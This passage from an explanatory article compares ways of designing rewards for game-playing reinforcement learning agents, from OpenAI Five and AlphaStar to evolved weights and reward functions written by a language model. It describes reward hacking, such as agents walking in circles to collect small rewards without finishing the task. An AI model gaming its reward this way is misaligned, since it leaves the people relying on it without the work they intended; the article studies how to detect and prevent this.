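The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the win-only agent also had a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds. The longer horizon was necessary because at 180 seconds, a win half an hour away keeps less than 0.01% of its weight. A longer horizon also makes returns harder to estimate, which may account for some of the slower learning. Training a third agent with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon would have helped separate the two effects.

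Every hero on a team receives the same reward for a win, so a win-only agent has full team spirit whatever the value of τ. The win-only heroes therefore lacked the individual rewards that OpenAI normally gave early in training, which may also have hurt their opening.

A win-only reward can fail completely in another game. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter *Quake III Arena*. A team scores a capture by taking the flag from the other team's base and carrying it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent that received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss learned nothing, although a game had only 4,500 steps, less than a quarter as many as a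 Dota 2 match.

Draws may explain the difference. Untrained players rarely capture a flag, so most of their games probably end 0–0 and give no reward. In Dota 2, creeps keep attacking even when the heroes play badly, so one team should eventually win. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation, but it suggests that whether a win-only reward can work depends on more than the length of a game. Untrained players also have to get different results often enough for the agent to learn from them.

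### Starting from human play

An agent that already knows something about the game can learn more from the result of a match. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, was trained on human games as well as by reinforcement learning. StarCraft players gather resources, build a base and raise an army. Their build order, the order in which they produce buildings and units, affects what they can do for the rest of the match.

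AlphaStar's reward combined the game's result with rewards for following human build orders. Berner and colleagues explain that during training AlphaStar also received statistics from recordings of human games, which guided decisions such as what to build next. OpenAI Five used hand-written rules for similar decisions, such as which items to buy.

These added rewards help with exploration. An unusual opening may give an advantage only after ten minutes, and an agent that tries it clumsily will usually lose and learn to avoid it. A reward for completing the opening encourages the agent to practise until it can play the opening properly. The result of the match then shows whether the opening was effective.

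The designer still has to decide how much imitation is worth relative to winning, though no longer how much a tower is worth relative to a kill. Suppose an agent is following a build order that suits a long match when its opponent attacks early. Switching to defence might raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50%. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, that adds 0.2 points to its expected reward. If the agent loses more than 0.2 points of imitation reward by abandoning the build order, it maximizes its total reward by keeping the plan that is less likely to win.

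AlphaStar also trained in a league of agents, some of which learned to beat particular groups of the others. The choice of opponents matters even when the reward depends only on winning, because a strategy that beats one group may lose to another. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from Tencent, reports that the final AlphaStar won 10 of 11 matches against professionals. That record is for the whole system, so it can't show how much the build-order rewards contributed.

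Language models have a similar head start because they learn from human text before reinforcement learning. This makes it more practical to train them on results alone, as most of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey do.

The model's initial success rate matters a great deal. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a batch of 32 attempts contains at least one success 97% of the time. If it succeeds in one attempt out of a thousand, only 3% of batches contain a success, and the rest give it nothing to imitate. Self-play avoids this problem in games without draws because every match has a winner, but that winner may have won by luck.

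### Separate value estimates

Tencent kept hand-set weights for its five-on-five *Honor of Kings* agent, but the agent's value function estimated the return separately for each of five groups of rewards, rather than giving a single estimate of the total as OpenAI Five's did. The table shows the groups and some of the weights.

| Group | What it includes | Examples of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Gold, experience, mana, attacking monsters, standing idle | Gold 0.005, experience 0.001 |
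| Kills, deaths and assists | These three, last hits, revealing hidden enemies, bonuses from powerful monsters | Kill 1, death −1, last hit 0.2 |
| Damage | The hero's own health, damage to enemy heroes | Health 3 |
| Pushing | Attacking towers and the enemy base | 1 each |
| Winning | Destroying the enemy base | 2.5 |

Destroying the enemy base earns the same reward as gaining 500 gold. A kill earns the same reward as gaining 200 gold, in addition to the reward for the gold it brings, whereas OpenAI deducted 0.6 for a kill to limit double counting.

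Each estimate comes from its own output of the network, called a value head. If V₁ to V₅ are the five estimates and R₁ to R₅ are the discounted sums of reward in each group, training minimises the average of

(R₁ − V₁)² + (R₂ − V₂)² + … + (R₅ − V₅)²

The agent then combines the estimates into one:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₅V₅

The weights w₁ to w₅ determine how much each head counts in the total. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits the idea to an earlier system for the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*.

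Separate estimates help because errors in a single total can cancel. Suppose the network predicts 1 point from farming and 1 point from winning, but the actual returns are 1.5 and 0.5. The total is 2 in both cases, so a network with one head has no error to correct. With two heads, each estimate is off by 0.5 and training corrects both. The network will then predict better in another situation where the hero can farm easily but has little chance of winning.

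The researchers tested the heads by training agents with equal time and computing power. Their baseline used a single value estimate, as OpenAI Five did. Adding separate heads raised the agent's Elo rating, and so did letting the value function see information about the opponents that was hidden from the policy. The finished agent uses only its policy, so it did not see this hidden information in real matches.

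The finished agent could play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17. It won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against highly ranked players. But Tencent had also changed how the agent learned new heroes and how it chose heroes before a match, so these results don't measure the effect of the value heads alone.

Better estimates can't correct wrong weights. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so perfect estimates of five reward components add up to the same total as one perfect estimate of the whole reward. In the earlier example where pushing wins more often but farming earns more reward, an agent with separate heads would predict 2.8 points for pushing (1.8 from gold and 1.0 from the result) and 3.5 for farming (3.0 and 0.5), so it would still choose farming.

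Separate heads do make this kind of mistake easier to find. The totals would show only that the agent prefers farming. The separate estimates would also show that the preference comes from gold and that the predicted chance of winning is lower when the agent farms.

### Evolving the weights

Jaderberg and colleagues let a program choose the weights for their Capture the Flag agents. The game already awarded points for events such as capturing a flag, using 13 different point values, and each agent had its own table that assigned a reward to each value. The researchers trained 30 agents at once and changed their tables according to which agents won.

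The method has two loops. If w(e) is an agent's reward for event e, then

- the inner loop adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of w(e₀) + γw(e₁) + γ²w(e₂) + …
- the outer loop adjusts the table w, along with training settings such as the learning rate, to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop works like selective breeding:

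1. The program estimates each agent's Elo rating from its training games.
2. It regularly compares an agent with another one from the population and estimates how often a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
3. If one agent is clearly weaker, it copies the stronger agent's network, reward table and training settings.
4. Each copied reward has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.
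5. The agent then trains for 1,000 games before it can change again, so that it has time to learn from its new rewards.

The paper gives 70% as the threshold for copying, but its wording would also let evenly matched agents copy each other. It probably means that the stronger agent had to have at least a 70% chance of winning, which is a gap of about 74 points per player under the paper's Elo formula.

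The tables change slowly. If the 13 rewards change independently, a copied table has about a 49% chance of at least one changed reward, and it rarely has more than two. Doubling a reward takes four increases of 20%, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

The agents' rewards changed substantially over 450,000 games. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later it fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base) doubled, as did the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag. The agents also spent more time defending their base toward the end of training. Selection produced these changes automatically, whereas OpenAI had to plan its increases in team spirit and horizon by hand.

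#### How much the agents gained

Synced (2019) gives the trained agents an Elo rating of 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. In this rating system, a team's strength is the sum of its players' ratings, so two agents should beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. In the tournament, two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than two agents.

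The best fixed-reward agent trained through self-play, with the game's own points as its reward. It improved at first but levelled off below strong human players. The gap between this agent and the full agent overstates the benefit of learned rewards, because the full agent also had 29 training partners, settings that evolved with the rewards, and a network that worked on two time scales. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a population with fixed rewards and concluded that combining all the components worked best.

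Accuracy and fast reactions explain only part of the agents' advantage over humans. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted in less than half the time. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than humans. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* reports that agents trained with reaction times similar to those of humans also performed well.

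#### What selection can miss

Selecting agents by wins can preserve an improvement that ordinary training on reward would miss. OpenAI's zeroed parameters raised the win rate to about 55%, and an outer loop that compared wins could in principle have kept them. With a 70% threshold, however, the loop would have needed several such improvements before selecting the improved agent.

Winning against the training population also doesn't guarantee winning against other opponents. After six hours of play on one complicated map, two professional game testers could consistently beat a pair of the agents. They studied which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games even after twelve hours of practice. The agents had rarely needed to vary their routes, because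 their training opponents never got to study one map for so long.

The outer loop copies a strong agent's reward table along with its network and can't easily separate their effects, so a poor table can spread because its agent had already learned to play well. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the selection as greedy, because it favours changes that help soon. A table that makes an agent worse for 5,000 games and better afterwards might disappear before its benefits show. They also report that keeping the population diverse was difficult.

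The amount of play needed is a further obstacle in longer games. A Capture the Flag game lasts five minutes, so 1,000 games take about 83 hours of play, while 1,000 Dota 2 matches of 45 minutes take 750 hours. OpenAI used most of its computing power on one agent, and a population of 30 would have had to share the same computing power or play far more matches.

### Rewards written by language models

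A language model can write the reward function as a program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why such programs go wrong and how to repair them. Most of its tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only nearby cells. In the DoorKey tasks, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment rewards it only for finishing.

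The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each task and asked it for a reward function. Its mistakes fell into two common types and one rarer one:

- **Reward flooding:** Small rewards for ordinary actions add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed only about 5% of its attempts.
- **Misunderstanding the game:** The function confuses one action with another or relies on information that the environment doesn't provide.
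- **Weak rewards:** The added rewards are too small to guide the agent.

To repair a reward function, the researchers trained an agent with it for 500 attempts. A program then compared the agent's average reward with its success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program warned that the agent might be collecting reward without doing the task. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, it warned that the reward might be too weak. The language model received its old function, both figures and any warning, and wrote a new version. After up to three rounds, the researchers trained a new agent with the final function for 3,000 attempts.

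The table shows how often agents completed five of the tasks at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first version | After repair | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
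| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Repair helped a lot in the first two tasks. In the last two, agents did best with no added reward, so a designer should always include an agent without added rewards in the comparison. Extra training can't explain the gains in the DoorKey task, because an agent without added rewards completed only 4.7% of attempts even when it trained for as long as the whole repair process took.

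#### Whether the diagnosis helps

The language model had a list of common mistakes to avoid when it repaired the functions, which gave them another advantage over the first versions. Wang and colleagues tested how much the list and the specific warnings each contributed.

| Information for the repair | DoorKey, 8 by 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Figures and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
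| Figures, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for most of the improvement in KeyCorridor. The further gain from the warnings may be due to chance in both tasks. The researchers also repeated the experiment with three language models, giving each the list and a full description of the environment from the start. Repair then raised the average success rate in five of six comparisons and lowered it in one, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 5 did best with repair, reaching 99.9% in both tasks, but its first versions had already reached 91.1% and 84.2% before repair.

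Trying several reward functions may work almost as well as repairing one. When the researchers had the model write three separate functions, tested each briefly and trained on the best, agents completed 92.3% of DoorKey attempts. On this task, the choice of function mattered far more than luck in training. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across functions, but only 0.3 points across repeated training runs on the same one.

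The warnings could also do harm. Simulated running and hopping tasks reward the agent for moving forward and have no finish, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, even though the average reward was about 2,000 in some runs. Every round triggered the warning about reward without success, so the language model removed parts of the reward function that had been working. In the hopping task, agents trained on the repaired functions scored 525, while agents with the ordinary reward scored 882 after the same number of attempts.

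The program would fail in the opposite way in Dota 2 self-play. The win rate stays at half and the average reward at zero, so the agent could learn to chase gold without triggering a warning. A designer would have to measure wins against fixed opponents and record each side's reward before subtracting the other's.

Short tests are also less reliable in long games. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, a flawed reward looked good early in training but later made the agent perform worse. Five hundred matches with an unskilled Dota 2 agent could reveal reward flooding, but not how a much stronger agent would exploit the reward. The grid worlds therefore offer little evidence about whether language models could set good weights for a game like Dota 2.

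Potential-based shaping could prevent one of these failures. Wang and colleagues let the model write any reward, with no guarantee that the best policy would stay the same. A designer could instead have the model write a potential Φ and calculate the rewards from Φ, so that walking in circles would bring no lasting gain. A poor potential could still slow down learning, as the straight-line distance did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task.

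### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods by what a person has to provide, what they cost and how they can still fail.

| Method | What a person specifies | Cost in training | How it can miss the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights (OpenAI Five) | Events, weights, corrections and discount factor | One agent, with frequent rewards to learn from | The weights can favour gold or kills over winning |
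| Win-only reward | The result and a long enough horizon | About ten times slower in one-on-one Dota 2; no learning in Capture the Flag | Discounting can favour quick wins, and a win through cheating still counts |
| Result plus human build orders (AlphaStar) | Human games and the value of following them | Learning from recordings, then training a league | The agent may follow a human plan when another would win more often |
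| Separate value estimates (Tencent) | Events, weights and groups | A few more network outputs | Wrong weights still lead to the wrong strategy |
| Evolved weights (Capture the Flag) | A list of events and rules for changing their rewards | 30 agents and enough games to compare them | Agents may win only against opponents like those in the population |
| Rewards written by a language model | A task description, usable game data and a measure of success | Up to 50% more attempts in the grid worlds | The reward may contain loopholes, and false warnings can make it worse |

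A designer could also combine some of these methods by using an outer loop to adjust the weights of Tencent's five reward groups, which would mean tuning five weights instead of one for each of the 13 rewards. The loop could raise the weight on winning if agents with a higher weight won more matches, while the value heads continued to predict each group separately. The weights within each group would stay as the designer had set them, so the loop could correct too much emphasis on farming but not a poor balance between gold and experience.
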